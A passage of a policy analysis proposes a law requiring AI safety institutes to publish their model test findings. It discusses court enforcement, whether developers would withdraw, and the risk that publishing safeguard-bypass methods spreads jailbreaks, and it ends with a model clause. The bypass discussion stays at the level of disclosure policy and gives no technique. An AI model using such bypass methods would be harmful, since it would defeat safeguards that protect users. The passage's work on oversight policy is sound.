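Drug trial reporting shows what can happen when nobody enforces a publication duty. US law requires companies to post many trial results on a public website. *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*, a study of newly approved drugs, found results for only 41% of completed trials. It also cites an investigation of more than 4,700 studies whose results should have been posted. About 32% had no results posted, and fewer than half had results posted on time.

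A government institute answers to ministers who may dislike a finding, though it might still behave better than a company. In the United States, anyone harmed by an agency's failure to act can ask a court to compel a specific step that the law requires. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that courts cannot use this power to enforce vague goals or dictate choices the law leaves to the agency. A court could therefore enforce a duty to publish each finding within 30 days, but not a duty to "promote transparency".

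The plaintiff also has to show a personal injury. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Court accepted that voters were injured because they couldn't get information they believed the law required a political group to disclose. An AI law should state that the public has a right to the findings and that any person may sue for them. It should also let the judge order publication to everyone, not just release to the person who sued.

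In Britain, someone with a "sufficient interest" could ask for judicial review, usually within three months. AISI is not a separate legal entity, so the duty should fall on the minister responsible for it.

### Whether developers would withdraw

A law that required the government to publish developers' failures would give developers a reason to stop lending their models for testing, and the public might then learn less than it does now.

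Nobody knows how likely this is, because neither institute has ever had a duty to publish. OpenAI's continued cooperation with AISI and Anthropic's reported decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 both happened under a voluntary system, so they are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a rule it can't negotiate.

The accident laws make a limited exception for this worry. The NTSB must withhold safety information that a company volunteered, but only if the information is unrelated to an investigation and the board finds that disclosure would discourage companies from volunteering more.

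A drafter can also discourage developers from withdrawing. If the duty covers tests of models already on sale, a developer that refuses early access will still face published results, but will have lost the chance to fix the flaws before launch. The institute could also name developers that refuse. Congress could reassure developers by keeping the findings out of lawsuits for damages, as it does with NTSB accident reports, though this would make it harder for victims to prove their case.

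These measures wouldn't replace everything the institutes could lose. Testers who buy ordinary access don't get a version with weakened safeguards, and they can't warn anyone before launch. So a government that depends on voluntary access might reasonably start with a narrow duty to publish only the conclusion and the main scores.

Compulsory testing would mostly remove this objection in the United States, but not in Britain, where an American developer could respond by launching there late or not at all.

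### Whether publication would spread dangerous methods

This objection applies to both voluntary and compulsory tests. It's a good reason to withhold document (d), perhaps permanently, because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

The risk of helping attackers is a weaker reason to withhold document (c). A reader who learns that the safeguards failed doesn't learn how to break them. The news might encourage attackers to try, but popular models attract attackers anyway, and customers who knew about the failure could take precautions.

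Cybersecurity researchers have long given companies a limited time to fix a flaw before disclosing it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally discloses a software vulnerability 45 days after first contacting the vendor, whether or not there is a fix. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. An AI law could allow a similar delay for a flaw that the developer hasn't fixed, as long as the delay ends on a set date.

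### Whether testers would soften their findings

Testers who know their reports will be published might write "some weaknesses" instead of "the safeguards fail", or give the bad news by phone. Voluntary testing probably makes this worse, because testers also need the developer to give them access to the next model, though compulsory testing wouldn't solve the problem.

AISI's criticism of GPT-6 Astra shows that testers can be blunt in public. But AISI chose to publish that finding, so it's only modest evidence of how testers would write if they had to publish everything.

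The drug law usefully requires the FDA to record disagreements within the review team and bars both management and the reviewer from altering a scientific review once it is final. The publication duty should also require testers to report the score, the number of attempts and the failure threshold they set beforehand, because numbers are harder to soften than adjectives.

The duty shouldn't cover the internal memo, document (e). Officials need somewhere to give candid advice, and if the memo stays private they have less reason to keep the measurements vague.

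### A model clause

This draft would suit either country, with "the Institute" standing for CAISI or for the minister responsible for AISI.

1. The Institute must publish each finding free of charge on its website, and name the model and its developer.
2. A finding is any score or conclusion that the Institute's staff reach by testing a model. The published version must include the model version, the number of attempts, the safeguards in place, the level that counted as a failure and any disagreement among the testers. Nobody outside the testing team may change it.
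3. The Institute must publish within 30 days of the test or the model's release, whichever is later. Access for selected customers counts as release. If the developer hasn't released the model a year after the test, the Institute must publish then.
4. The Institute may remove only working instructions for an attack, confidential information that the developer supplied, and classified information. It must explain each removal, and it must always publish an unclassified conclusion.
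5. If announcing an unfixed flaw would create a serious risk, the director may delay publication once, by up to 60 days, and must tell the responsible legislative committee why.
6. The Institute must send the finding to the developer at least 15 days before publication and publish any reply with it. An objection doesn't extend the deadline. The Institute must correct errors as prominently as it made them.
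7. These duties apply despite any agreement. The Institute must publish its testing agreements, without the developer's confidential technical details.
8. Each year the Institute must list its tests, the date it published each finding, and any developer that refused a test.
9. Any person may ask a court to order publication, and the court may read the full finding in private.

### The example file under the model clause

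Suppose the institute finishes its test on March 1 and the developer releases the model on April 1. The institute must send the developer the finding by April 16 and publish it by May 1. If the flaw is dangerous and still unfixed, the director can postpone publication until June 30 at the latest.

| Document | What the public gets |
|---|---|
| (a) Testing agreement | The text, without the developer's confidential technical details |
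| (b) Developer's technical details | Nothing confidential |
| (c) Scores and conclusion | The conclusion, and the scores unless they are classified, with the developer's reply |
| (d) Method of the bypass | A statement that the bypass exists, without the working instructions |
| (e) Internal memo | Nothing under this clause; freedom-of-information law still applies |

### Three small changes that would empty it

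A committee could make any of these changes in a few minutes, and each sounds harmless.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| In paragraph 1, add "as appropriate" after "publish each finding" | The Institute decides which findings are appropriate to publish, and a court has little to enforce |
| In paragraph 2, change "any score or conclusion" to "any final score or conclusion" | The Institute can label its results preliminary, send them to the developer and never finish the final version |
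| In paragraph 7, change "despite any agreement" to "subject to any agreement" | Developers ask for secrecy before they lend a model, and the Institute has a strong incentive to accept |
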